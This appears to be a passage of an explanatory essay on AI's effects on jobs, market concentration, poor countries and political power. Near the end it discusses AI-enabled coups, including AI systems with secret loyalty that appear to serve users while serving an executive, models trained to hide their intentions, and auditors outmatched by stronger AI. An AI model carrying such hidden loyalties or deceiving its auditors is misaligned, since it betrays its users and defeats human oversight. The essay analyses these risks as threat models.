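The sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 explains almost none of the gap in these data. Education explains about half. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as schooling lost during the pandemic. Or AI may have hurt them, because it is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach. These two explanations are hard to separate with these data, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. But exposed occupations that employ few graduates also lost young workers, which is some evidence that AI is a cause.

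The timing also makes it hard to attribute the decline to AI. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic and had been losing ground since mid-2020, long before ChatGPT. By November 2022 they were roughly back to their pre-pandemic position relative to other jobs. They then fell about 17 points further, which a return to normal would not explain. But the dashboard attributes the early part of this fall mostly to causes other than AI, because with the fullest set of controls the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024.

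The most serious doubt is whether ADP's clients represent the country. The sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. In it, young workers in the most exposed fifth fell 13 points behind those in the least exposed from 2022 to 2024. The government's American Community Survey shows a gap of only 2 points, which could easily be chance. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the researchers' August 2026 revision, attributes the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to a change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. The comparison stops in 2024, so it can't settle whether the later widening is real.

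Other researchers disagree about both the facts and the cause. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) mentions a study by Johnston and Makridis, who found that employment grew more in sectors exposed to AI up to 2024, and one by Tucker, who found less hiring of young people in exposed industries. Using job advertisements and online career profiles, Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce that result with payroll data.

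In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) studied unemployment among Americans aged 22 to 25 who had left education with a bachelor's degree. They looked at the summer of 2026, when they thought AI might be common enough at work for its effects to show. Unemployment had not risen significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Also counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change the conclusion.

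These findings can be consistent with the payroll data, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but takes a job in a shop counts as employed, and may earn much less. Fairlie and Wu's results make it unlikely that AI has already shut large numbers of graduates out of work altogether, but they give little information about the quality of the jobs graduates find.

Most of this evidence is consistent with Federal Reserve governor Barr's judgement that AI had displaced relatively few workers by November 2026. Reuters reported that he saw signs of replacement mainly among younger, less experienced workers. He urged the country to prepare for "serious short-term disruptions", because workers would find it hard to adjust to rapid change, but he did not predict mass job losses. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar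 jobs within one to five years. Sam Altman of OpenAI has since said that he expected more displacement than has occurred.

### Skilled workers in economic models

Economists have long attributed part of the pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers to the falling price of equipment. If computers make an engineer more productive but can do a filing clerk's work, cheaper computers raise the engineer's pay relative to the clerk's. In *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026) ask whether AI has the same effect.

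Luduvice and Pinheiro treat AI chips as a separate kind of capital. Adjusted for quality, the price of these chips fell by 97% between 2013 and 2024, and the stock grew from $15 billion to $625 billion between 2018 and 2024. In the model, skilled workers and ordinary equipment form a bundle, and AI capital combines with that bundle. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of about 0.89 between AI capital and the bundle. Because this is below 1, the two are complements. As AI capital becomes more plentiful, a growing share of their joint income therefore goes to the bundle.

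The effect is weak, since 0.89 is close to the dividing line. Under the earlier formula for capital and labour income, a tenfold rise in AI capital relative to the bundle would reduce AI's income relative to the bundle's by only about a quarter. AI also has a weight of just 2.4% in production, so the estimate describes an economy that had hardly begun to use it. Luduvice and Pinheiro assume that AI combines only with the skilled bundle, so the estimate can't show whether AI replaces unskilled workers. It also doesn't distinguish senior from junior professionals. AI could complement skilled workers as a whole while replacing the youngest of them, which is roughly the pattern in the payroll data.

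In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) classify workers by their relation to AI instead of by skill. Some do work that AI can take over, such as routine coding or translation. Others, such as machine learning engineers, are needed to build AI but could also work elsewhere. A third group, which includes doctors and teachers, fits neither description.

At first AI is too unproductive to compete with anyone. Once its productivity passes a threshold, a substitution phase begins, in which AI gradually takes over the replaceable workers' tasks. During this phase, replaceable workers can earn no more than the AI that could do their work costs. That cost depends in turn on the wages of the people who build AI. Combining these two conditions gives:

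builders' wage / replaceable workers' wage = (*k* × *A*)^(1 / *b*)

*A* is the productivity of AI production, *b* is the builders' share of the cost of making AI, and *k* is a constant that depends only on *b*. The wage ratio doesn't depend on the number of workers in each group, so training more engineers would increase AI production without narrowing the gap. If builders account for half the cost, doubling *A* during this phase quadruples the wage ratio.

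To see what happens to each group's pay, suppose that the three groups are equally large and equally important in producing final goods, and that builders account for half the cost of AI. The model's equations then give these results, as multiples of the values at the start of the phase:

| AI productivity | Total output | Replaceable workers' wage | Builders' wage | Other workers' wage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
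| × 1.00 | × 1.00 | × 1.00 | × 1.00 | × 1.00 |
| × 1.41 | × 1.04 | × 0.69 | × 1.39 | × 1.04 |
| × 1.73 | × 1.10 | × 0.55 | × 1.65 | × 1.10 |

By the end of the phase (last row), the economy produces 10% more, but replaceable workers earn 45% less than before, and builders earn three times as much as replaceable workers. When AI producers compete, all income in the model goes to workers, so the labour share never falls. The increase in inequality is therefore entirely between workers, and any shift of income to owners would add to it. A monopolist that kept the price of AI high would slow these changes and make wages less unequal, but the economy would also produce less.

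These wage losses depend on people staying in their group. If translators could retrain as nurses, their pay would fall less, and nurses would share some of the loss because more people would compete for their jobs. There are small signs of a shift among beginners. According to the dashboard, the number of home health aides aged 22 to 25 has grown faster than the number of older aides. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switch between more and less exposed occupations.

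## How AI changes the gaps between firms and between countries

A firm that replaces its clerks with AI usually has to buy the AI from another company. If many suppliers compete for its business, most of the savings stay with the firm and its customers. A single supplier could raise its price until it took most of the savings itself. The number of suppliers therefore affects how AI developers and other firms share the gains. It also matters to poor countries, most of which will have to buy their AI from abroad.

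### Why large developers have lower costs

A developer first trains a general-purpose model on huge amounts of text and other data. It then adapts the model to particular uses and pays for computing each time someone uses it. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) explains how these costs favour large developers. Training is very expensive, but each use is cheap. Google's Gemini Ultra needed an estimated $130 million of computing to train in 2023. In late 2024, OpenAI charged $1 for 100,000 tokens (pieces of text about as long as a syllable), which was probably close to its own cost.

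Training costs the same whether a model has a thousand users or a billion, so the average cost per user falls as more people join:

average cost = *F* / *n* + *v*

*F* is the fixed cost of training, *n* is the number of users, and *v* is the cost of serving one user. Suppose training costs $10 billion a year and serving a user costs $20 a year.

| Users | Training cost per user | Average cost per user |
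| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 million | $1,000 | $1,020 |
| 100 million | $100 | $120 |
| 500 million | $20 | $40 |
| 1 billion | $10 | $30 |

A developer with a billion users could charge each of them $60 a year and make $30 billion in profit. A developer with an equally good model but only 100 million users would have to charge $120 to break even. Specialising offers smaller developers little protection, because a large developer can use the same model to check computer code, edit text and plan holidays, spreading its training cost over many industries.

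Rising training costs also reduce the number of developers that a market can support. Suppose customers pay $40 billion a year more than it costs to serve them. That is enough for four developers that each spend $10 billion on training. If training costs then triple to $30 billion per developer while the $40 billion doubles to $80 billion, there is only enough for two. Korinek and Vipra think rising training costs push the industry towards monopoly, but they say it is unclear whether training costs or expected profits will grow faster.

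The cost of training a leading model has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued, according to an estimate cited in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025). Developers' total spending on computing is much higher. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Our latest work* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

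These figures show how much money a new competitor would need, but they overstate the advantage of size. Part of Anthropic's spending pays for serving customers and grows with the number of users. A newcomer can also rent computers instead of building a data centre, although the rent has to cover the owner's costs.

### Chips, data and better research tools

Money alone may not be enough, because AI chips are scarce. In early 2024 the bank Wells Fargo estimated that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors. Google's chips, TPUs, have since become a substantial alternative. The chip company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the total computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. But Epoch AI reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply.

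Electricity could become another constraint. Schön and colleagues cite a projection that the world's data centres will need 171 to 219 gigawatts by 2030, up from about 60 in 2023.

Developers without their own data centres often depend on companies that compete with them. In 2024 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive supplier of cloud computing and was also developing its own models. Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft could use this position to strangle OpenAI.

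Data gives established developers a smaller advantage than one might expect. Google can train on YouTube videos, and Musk's xAI can train on posts from the social network X. Newcomers also find it harder to collect public text than the first developers did, since 79% of US news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software by 2024. Conversations with users provide training data too, but Korinek and Vipra say these conversations are not the main source of improvement. They cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that a developer with less data can catch up if each extra batch of data helps less than the one before. Users of a chatbot such as ChatGPT gain little when other people join, unlike users of a social network, but habit still makes them slow to switch.

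The most unusual advantage comes from using AI to build better AI. A developer with a strong unreleased model can use it to write code and run experiments for the next one. Suppose the leading developer is six months ahead and its private model lets it work 20% faster than its nearest rival. After a year, the rival would need 8.4 months to reach the point the leader had already reached. After five years, it would need 18 months. If the speed advantage grew along with the lead, the gap would widen even faster.

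A leading developer that uses its own AI to improve its models can keep extending its lead only if further progress does not become difficult too quickly. It must also keep its best tools to itself, since rivals can use a released model in their own research. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (July 2026), Barr of the Federal Reserve suggested that this feedback could give today's leaders a greater advantage than earlier computing companies had. Developers use their own tools heavily. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as "soaring", but spending does not measure how much faster OpenAI improves its models as a result.

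### Falling prices and close rivals

So far, no developer has kept a large lead for long. In September 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4, according to Korinek and Vipra. They compared the leading models on a public ranking in which people choose the better of two answers. The ranking uses a formula from chess:

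probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d* / 400))

Here *d* is A's score minus B's. The top two models, from OpenAI and Google, were 37 points apart, so users would prefer OpenAI's answer only about 55% of the time. xAI ranked third 17 months after its founding, which suggests that a newcomer with enough money could still catch up. In November 2026 the top two models on Epoch AI's capability index also came from different companies, Anthropic and OpenAI.

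Prices have fallen even faster than the rankings have changed. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) measures the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question. The table gives the average rates of decline from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the same research.

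| What the price buys | Fall per quarter | Fall per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A given score, average of all tests | 47% | 13-fold |
| A given score on game-based puzzles | 39–43% | 7- to 10-fold |
| A given score in mathematics | 50–52% | 16- to 19-fold |
| A score that models have only just reached | 66% | 75-fold |
| A score that models reached two years ago | 32% | 4.7-fold |

The last two rows may reflect competition. Roodman and Bye suggest that a developer can briefly charge extra for a new ability, until rivals and better technology bring the price down.

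The yearly fall in cost varies widely around the average, depending on the test and the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year. The cost of answering test questions also excludes some costs of real work. A commenter under Roodman and Bye's post argued that businesses also pay for retries and for people to check the results, and that these costs probably fall much more slowly.

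Another commenter, Nils Lehr, objected that investors' money lets AI companies sell at a loss, so part of the fall in price may come from this subsidy. The subsidy can't explain most of the fall, because even if GPT-5.6 Luna's true cost were ten times its price, the science test would still have become more than 70 times cheaper.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit what developers can charge. In 2025 the best ones that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. To keep charging high prices, a company therefore has to keep improving its models or offer a better service around them. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, because those companies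 also keep making a given level of ability cheaper. If so, the leaders keep more of the market, but their customers still get lower prices.

Fierce competition between AI developers could still end in monopoly. Korinek and Vipra describe how many online platform markets began with many competitors, all losing money in the hope of dominating the market. Most failed, and the few survivors earned monopoly profits. In 2024, AI prices barely covered the cost of serving customers, which left developers little to pay for training. Low prices could therefore be a sign of a healthy market or of one where most firms will fail. Several developers paying for their training out of revenue for years would be better evidence of lasting competition.

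The price figures are also a poor guide to the most capable models. A shop that wants help with its accounts can use last year's model at a thirteenth of the price, but a trading firm may need the best model available because its competitors have it. If enough customers need the best model, a few developers can earn large profits even while older abilities become almost free. Anthropic and OpenAI already earn about $14 million and $6.5 million in revenue per employee, more than any large public technology company, according to Epoch AI. But both companies also spend enormous sums on computing, so high revenue doesn't necessarily mean high profit.

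### Barr's two futures

In a lecture at Yale on 12 November 2026, Governor Barr described two ways the AI market could develop (*Speech by Governor Barr on artificial intelligence and inequality*). In one, developers keep competing and AI becomes "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", much as the internet did, according to Reuters. Small businesses then get skills and information that only large firms could afford before. In the other, a few companies win, and the gains go mainly to their owners and investors.

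IANS's *US* (2026), a news agency report on Barr's speech, gives the conditions he attached to each future, though he did not predict which would come about. The commodity future requires wide competition and becomes more likely if smaller language models can meet most of a business's needs. The concentrated future follows if the leading AI companies capture most of the returns on investment and smaller businesses struggle to get comparable technology. Barr said competition had kept access relatively broad so far. The evidence on prices and open-weight models supports him, at least for everyday tasks.

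In the concentrated future, the gap would also grow between firms that use AI but don't build it. In July Barr said that firms with less access to improving models would raise their productivity more slowly and fall steadily further behind. A supplier can create such a gap by choosing who gets a model first. OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which Korinek and Vipra say put them ahead of their competitors. A head start of a few weeks, which may not matter much to a language-learning app, could matter a great deal if each new model could do the work of a whole department.

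Cheap AI would not necessarily reduce inequality between workers and owners. Competition among AI suppliers makes it cheaper to replace clerks, so more employers may do it. Barr acknowledged in July that competition alone would not reduce inequality. In November he said the outcome would also depend on workers' bargaining power and on whether AI replaced people or made them more productive.

### How poor countries have caught up

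For about 75 years, the world's poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Trammell and Patel explain that rich countries have to invent new technology to grow, whereas poor countries can import existing machines and methods. Poor countries also have many workers who produce little because they lack equipment. A sewing machine, for example, adds far more to the output of someone who sews by hand than to that of someone who already has a modern machine.

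A simple growth model shows the effect. Suppose two countries have the same technology, and the poor one has a tenth as much capital per worker. Output per worker is proportional to capital per worker raised to the power 0.4, so the poor country produces about 40% as much per worker (0.1^0.4 ≈ 0.4). An extra unit of capital adds about four times as much output there as in the rich country. Suppose also that both countries invest the same share of output, that 5% of capital wears out each year, and that the rich country has stopped growing. The table gives the poor country's output per person as a share of the rich country's, both in this case and in one where machines do all the work.

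| | At the start | After 25 years | After 50 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machines need workers | 40% | 75% | 89% |
| Machines do all the work | 10% | 10% | 10% |

With full automation, a machine adds as much output in a poor country as in a rich one, and the poor country's workers no longer give it an advantage. If the poor country has a tenth of the rich country's capital per person, it has a tenth of the income per person. That ratio stays the same if both countries keep investing the same share of their output. Trammell and Patel also conclude that countries' incomes per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital they started with.

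Countries have caught up less reliably than the model implies. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that importing machines works only with suitable institutions, education and culture, which many countries have struggled to build.

### When machines compete with cheap labour

Poor countries could find it harder to catch up with rich ones long before full automation. In *Artificial Intelligence Could Mean Large Increases in Prosperity* (Naked Capitalism, 2021), a summary of their work, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz write that dozens of countries escaped poverty by exporting natural resources or manufactured goods made with cheap labour. They call AI a "triple threat" to this strategy. Their full paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), argues that AI could reduce the need for labour, reduce the need for natural resources,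 and concentrate profits in a few firms in powerful countries.

Automation can threaten factory workers even in countries where wages are low. Suppose a garment worker earns $40,000 a year in a rich country and $4,000 in a poor one, and a machine that does the same work costs $10,000 a year. Employing the worker in the poor country is still cheapest. If the machine's cost falls to $3,000 a year, the poor country's workers have to accept lower pay or lose their orders. Firms might also put the machines in the rich country, close to customers, and the poor country could then lose the whole factory. Call centres and other office services may face this competition sooner than garment factories, because software can do their work without a robot.

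Korinek and Stiglitz point out that even when automation lowers wages, everyone can gain from the extra output if the winners compensate the losers. A government can tax the winners and pay the losers within its own country, but there is no world government to do the same between countries, and national governments care mainly about their own citizens.

Exporters of natural resources face a similar danger. Korinek and Stiglitz use a model in which skilled workers and resource owners each receive a fixed share of world output. If AI helps the world use resources more sparingly, the resource owners' share could fall, for example, from 20% to 15%. Their income would then fall by a quarter if world output stayed the same, and output would have to grow by a third to make up the loss.

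Some countries could still do well. Korinek and Stiglitz think China may be among the winners, because its economy no longer depends so heavily on cheap labour. Trammell and Patel expect countries with the natural resources that an automated economy needs to keep some chance of catching up, and they note that American firms are already building data centres in the Gulf states. Korinek and Stiglitz stress that their forecast, written in early 2021 before ChatGPT, is very uncertain. Experts disagreed then, and still do, about whether AI would change the economy only modestly or more than any earlier technology.

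### Gaps in computing power and use

Computing power is very unevenly distributed, even among the leading countries. The Chinese company Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to a November 2026 estimate by Epoch AI. This comparison of two sites doesn't measure the gap between the two countries. Stewart reports that chip supply chain disruptions would affect China more than the United States, and that trade data suggest smugglers brought $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia. But many Chinese developers release open-weight models, so a country with fewer chips can still supply AI to the rest of the world.

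Poor countries are much further behind. A one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion, which is more than many of them produce in a year. Most will have to rent computing power or buy finished AI services from abroad, and the profits will go to foreign owners.

Access to AI does not guarantee that people use it. In the Federal Reserve's latest household survey, which Barr cites, 43% of American workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10% of those with at most a high school education. If the same pattern holds between countries, those with fewer graduates and office jobs will use AI less, even at the same price. Language is another barrier, because models learn mainly from written text, and far more of it exists in English than in most African languages. People who speak only a local language may therefore get worse answers.

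### The case that poor countries gain most

Poor countries could also gain more than rich ones from cheap AI, because they have fewer experts. An AI doctor might be the only source of medical advice for a patient in a village without a clinic, while a patient in Boston might use it for a second opinion. The same applies to teachers, engineers and accountants. At the prices Roodman and Bye report, the cost of answers to 1,000 difficult science questions fell from about $300 in January 2025, more than a village school could pay, to 40 cents in mid-2026, which it could easily afford.

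A country does not need to train its own models to benefit from AI. Epoch AI argues that billions of people could use open models, because they can run on a personal computer. Barr has suggested that AI could give people tutoring, coaching and programming help that once required wealth or exceptional schooling, and could help someone with a good business idea but no training in finance. Korinek and Stiglitz see opportunities for poor countries to use AI in farming and services as export manufacturing declines.

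But good advice is not always enough. A village may have no medicine for the illness that an AI doctor identifies. In the Kenyan trial, cheap AI advice did not clearly raise average profits, and it seemed to hurt the businesses that were already struggling.

Cheap AI can also make a country better off even as it reduces the country's export income. Suppose a country earns 30% of its income from exports such as garments, and automation abroad lowers their price by a fifth. The country loses about 6% of its income. If AI also cuts by 90% the cost of services that make up 8% of the country's spending, it gains about 7%, for a small net gain. But if a few suppliers kept prices high and the cost of those services fell by only half, the gain would be 4% and the country would lose overall. Even in the better case, garment workers who lost their jobs could end up much poorer, because the savings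 are spread among everyone who uses the services.

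## How economic power becomes political power

Rich people and companies can buy political influence by hiring lobbyists and paying for election campaigns. But neither they nor a ruler can run a country without other people to work, pay taxes, fight, administer the state and accept its authority. People who can refuse to do these things have some power even if they own nothing, and they could lose that power if AI made their help unnecessary.

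In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes the worst case as a "tail risk", an unlikely but very bad outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy in a few hands and breaks democratic institutions. Carvalho thinks fears of malicious superintelligence and killer robots have overshadowed this danger.

### What rulers need people for

A general strike can stop a country because transport, power stations and hospitals need staff. That dependence would end only if machines could do nearly all the work in an economy, and no such machines exist in late 2026. AI agents can finish many software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but Barr judged in November that AI had displaced relatively few workers. Robots are further behind. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18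 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but adds that robots would need much better technology to match people at every task.

Governments also depend on taxing wages. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) reports that corporate taxes supplied only 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022. Suppose a government taxes wages at 30% and income from capital at 15%, and workers receive half of a national income of 100. It collects 15 from wages and 7.5 from capital. If workers' share of income drops to 10%, it collects 3 from wages and 13.5 from capital. The portion of its revenue that comes from workers falls from 67% to 18%, and total revenue falls by 27% unless output grows or the government taxes capital more heavily. This shift requires AI to generate most of a country's income, and in 2026 American workers still receive about half.

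The number of people an army needs has affected politics for thousands of years. Drago and Laine give an example from *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), by McInnes and colleagues. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of charioteers could have bronze weapons, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron later armed masses of foot soldiers, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. A fully automated army would shift power back towards a small elite. Such an army would need machines that can hold ground, guard buildings and keep themselves supplied and repaired. Partly autonomous drones exist, but no army in 2026 can do without soldiers, drivers and mechanics.

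Officials can refuse orders too. In 1973 President Nixon told the attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy resigned instead. A third official carried out the order, but the resignations caused an outcry that helped end Nixon's presidency. An AI system in their place might have obeyed. Language models can already draft letters, check forms and summarise files, but no government has systems that could run a ministry without supervision.

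Finally, rulers need consent, which in a democracy means votes. No AI capability changes that while elections stay free, but AI could weaken the need for consent indirectly, through propaganda or through surveillance that finds opponents before they organise. The surveillance technology exists, but there is much less reason to think that any AI system can persuade most voters to support whatever its owner wants.

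A ruler may not need to escape all five kinds of dependence. Soldiers protect a strike when they refuse to fire on the strikers, so a ruler with an automated army could force other people to comply, at least for a while.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money through taxes or profits, and because they can remove a government by voting or revolting. A state that relies on income tax gains from good schools, because educated citizens earn more. A software company that needs scarce engineers offers them high pay and free meals. If AI could replace workers, states and companies would no longer gain from investing in people, which Drago and Laine call the "intelligence curse".

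They expect it to begin inside companies, with what they call pyramid replacement. Firms first hire fewer beginners, then do without junior staff, and eventually replace managers. If an AI system did a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs, a firm that kept its junior staff would lose to competitors that didn't. The US payroll data on young workers fit the first step but show no sign yet of the later ones.

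As wages shrank, states would come to depend on taxes from AI companies and other large firms. Spending on schools and hospitals would no longer pay for itself through higher tax revenue, and people without an income would find it harder to demand these services. A government that tried to support everyone by taxing AI companies might also fall behind states that taxed them less.

A common objection is that people will always want some human services, such as teaching. Drago and Laine reply that parents may want human teachers, but nobody would have an incentive to fund the schools. That is true only if the parents have lost their political power as well as their income. Retired people earn little in wages, but democracies still spend heavily on their pensions and health care, partly because they vote. The curse directly removes the economic reason Drago and Laine give for investing in people,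 but it removes the political reason only if economic weakness eventually undermines voting.

Drago and Laine think a democracy would decay if it no longer needed its workers. They cite the historian Ian Morris, who argues that nearly all farming societies became hierarchical because hierarchy suited farming, and that industrial states became freer because they needed educated workers and wealthy consumers. Those changes took generations or longer, so they give little idea of how quickly a democracy might decay.

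### What research on oil states found

The main evidence for the intelligence curse is an analogy with the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A state that gets its revenue from oil or minerals has less reason to develop a population it can tax. According to Drago and Laine, oil supplies about 75% of state revenue in Saudi Arabia and 30% in Norway.

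Oil states have treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each was ruled by a single autocrat for decades. Oman expanded its public services, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's circle kept the money, and infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, because rulers who fear an uprising build welfare states to prevent one.

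Norway avoided the curse through good government. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per citizen. But Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic escaped the harm.

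Other researchers doubt that natural resources do much harm. Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte (2008), in *The Resource Curse Revisited and Revised*, pointed out a flaw in the usual measure, which divides a country's resource exports by its total income. A badly governed country with few other industries scores high on this measure because the rest of its economy is weak, so poor government may cause dependence on resources rather than result from it. When they measured the value of the resources themselves, countries with more of them tended to grow faster and have better institutions.

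In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared each country's politics before and after its resource income rose, over long periods that in some cases began in the 19th century. They found no general tendency towards dictatorship. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil began to hinder moves to democracy after the 1970s, when governments in many developing countries took over oil revenue that had gone to foreign companies.

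The political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, whom a commenter quotes in an online discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, wrote that economies in oil states shape institutions "and, in turn, are shaped by them". Taken together, the evidence supports a narrower claim than the word "curse" implies: resource income mainly helps those who already control the state, and does most harm where institutions are already weak.

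### How far AI resembles oil

AI and oil both need a great deal of capital, and a few organisations control most of the supply of each. Drago and Laine think the intelligence curse would be stronger than the resource curse. Oil runs out, which gives even an autocrat a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs engineers, soldiers and clerks. AI would keep improving and could eventually replace those workers too.

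This also makes Norway's example less reassuring. Norwegians who don't work in the oil industry still do most of the country's work and pay most of its taxes. No country has yet tested whether good institutions can survive when the state needs almost nobody's labour. Oman's route may be less reliable too. Drago and Laine argue that a state with advanced AI could detect nearly every threat of revolt and suppress the rest with cheap autonomous drones, so its ruler would have less to fear.

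Other differences weaken the curse or at least change who benefits. Governments own most of the world's oil, but private companies own the leading AI systems. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil strengthened rulers once they received the money themselves. AI profits would at first strengthen the companies and their shareholders. A government would have to tax or take over those companies to fund itself from AI as Saudi Arabia does from oil. Many countries have no large AI company to tax, so their governments could lose tax revenue from wages without gaining any from AI.

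Unlike oil, open-weight AI models can be copied, and anyone with enough hardware can run one. The price of a given level of AI ability has also been falling fast. If competition keeps prices close to costs, there may be no large stream of AI profits for anyone to control. The resource curse would then depend on who owns the computers, energy and land that AI needs.

Oil states also sell mostly to foreigners, but a world economy has no foreign customers, so companies might still need ordinary people as consumers. Drago and Laine reply that owners could instead trade land, energy and computing with each other, and direct production towards whatever they wanted, such as a colony on Mars. This is logically possible, but today's AI companies are far from it, since their customers are mostly businesses that in turn sell to ordinary people.

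### How a small group could seize power

Rulers could also use AI to escape their dependence on people deliberately. Davidson and colleagues describe how a head of state, a military leader or the head of an AI company might use advanced AI to stage a coup, even in an established democracy. They name three risk factors:

- **Singular loyalty.** A leader replaces soldiers or officials with AI systems that obey the leader alone. In one of their scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict.
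- **Secret loyalty.** An AI developer's chief executive has systems built that appear to serve their users but actually serve the executive. Those systems then help to build the next generation and pass the loyalty on, until governments and armies use them without knowing it.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people keep the most capable systems to themselves and gain an advantage in strategy, weapons research or cyberattacks that no rival can match.

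They take the danger seriously because such a workforce could be so large. They estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could have computers performing about 10^23 operations per second. If a human brain performs 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second, and AI systems become as efficient as brains, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion human-equivalent systems. Restrepo's higher brain estimates, 10^16 to 10^18, would reduce this to between 100,000 and 10 million systems, still far more than the number of people any plotter has commanded in secret.

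All three risk factors assume AI that surpasses top human experts in strategy, weapons development and cyberattacks, which is far beyond what existed when the paper appeared in April 2025. Replacing soldiers also requires robots that nobody can build yet. Models have improved a great deal since then, especially at programming and computer security, so exclusive access is probably the closest of the three to happening. By the time the paper appeared, researchers had already trained models to hide their intentions, but only in basic ways that were easy to discover. Davidson and colleagues accept that detection will improve too, but they worry that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they audit.

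Their argument shows that AI could remove an important obstacle to a coup, the need for many people to cooperate, but they don't estimate how many leaders would attempt a coup or how likely one is to happen. They note that coups have been rare in stable democracies, and they expect strong pressure for military and government systems to obey the law.

A deliberate seizure of power is misuse. It fails the one-agent test for structural risk because changing the would-be dictator's ambitions would prevent the coup. But the conditions that make a coup possible can be structural. Davidson and colleagues expect armies to automate because each fears falling behind its rivals, and an honest general who refused to automate might lose the job to someone less cautious.

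Power can also become concentrated without anyone planning it. Suppose a government automates one office each year to save money, collects less of its revenue from taxes on wages, and consults the few companies that understand its systems. Each decision is legal and may be sensible, yet after 20 years the government depends far less on its citizens and far more on its suppliers. Timcke (2025), in *AI, Inequality, and Democratic Backsliding*, argues that concentrated ownership threatens democracy more fundamentally than AI misinformation does. When the rich can outbid everyone else for politicians and media, they undermine political equality "regardless of intention". Researchers call the extreme form of this structural drift gradual disempowerment.

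Audits for secret loyalties and laws that make the armed forces refuse illegal orders are aimed at people plotting to seize power. They would do little to stop a gradual, legal transfer of influence from voters to companies.

### Lobbying

AI companies' political spending is easy to observe because US law requires them to report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an investigation by the watchdog organisation POGO. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

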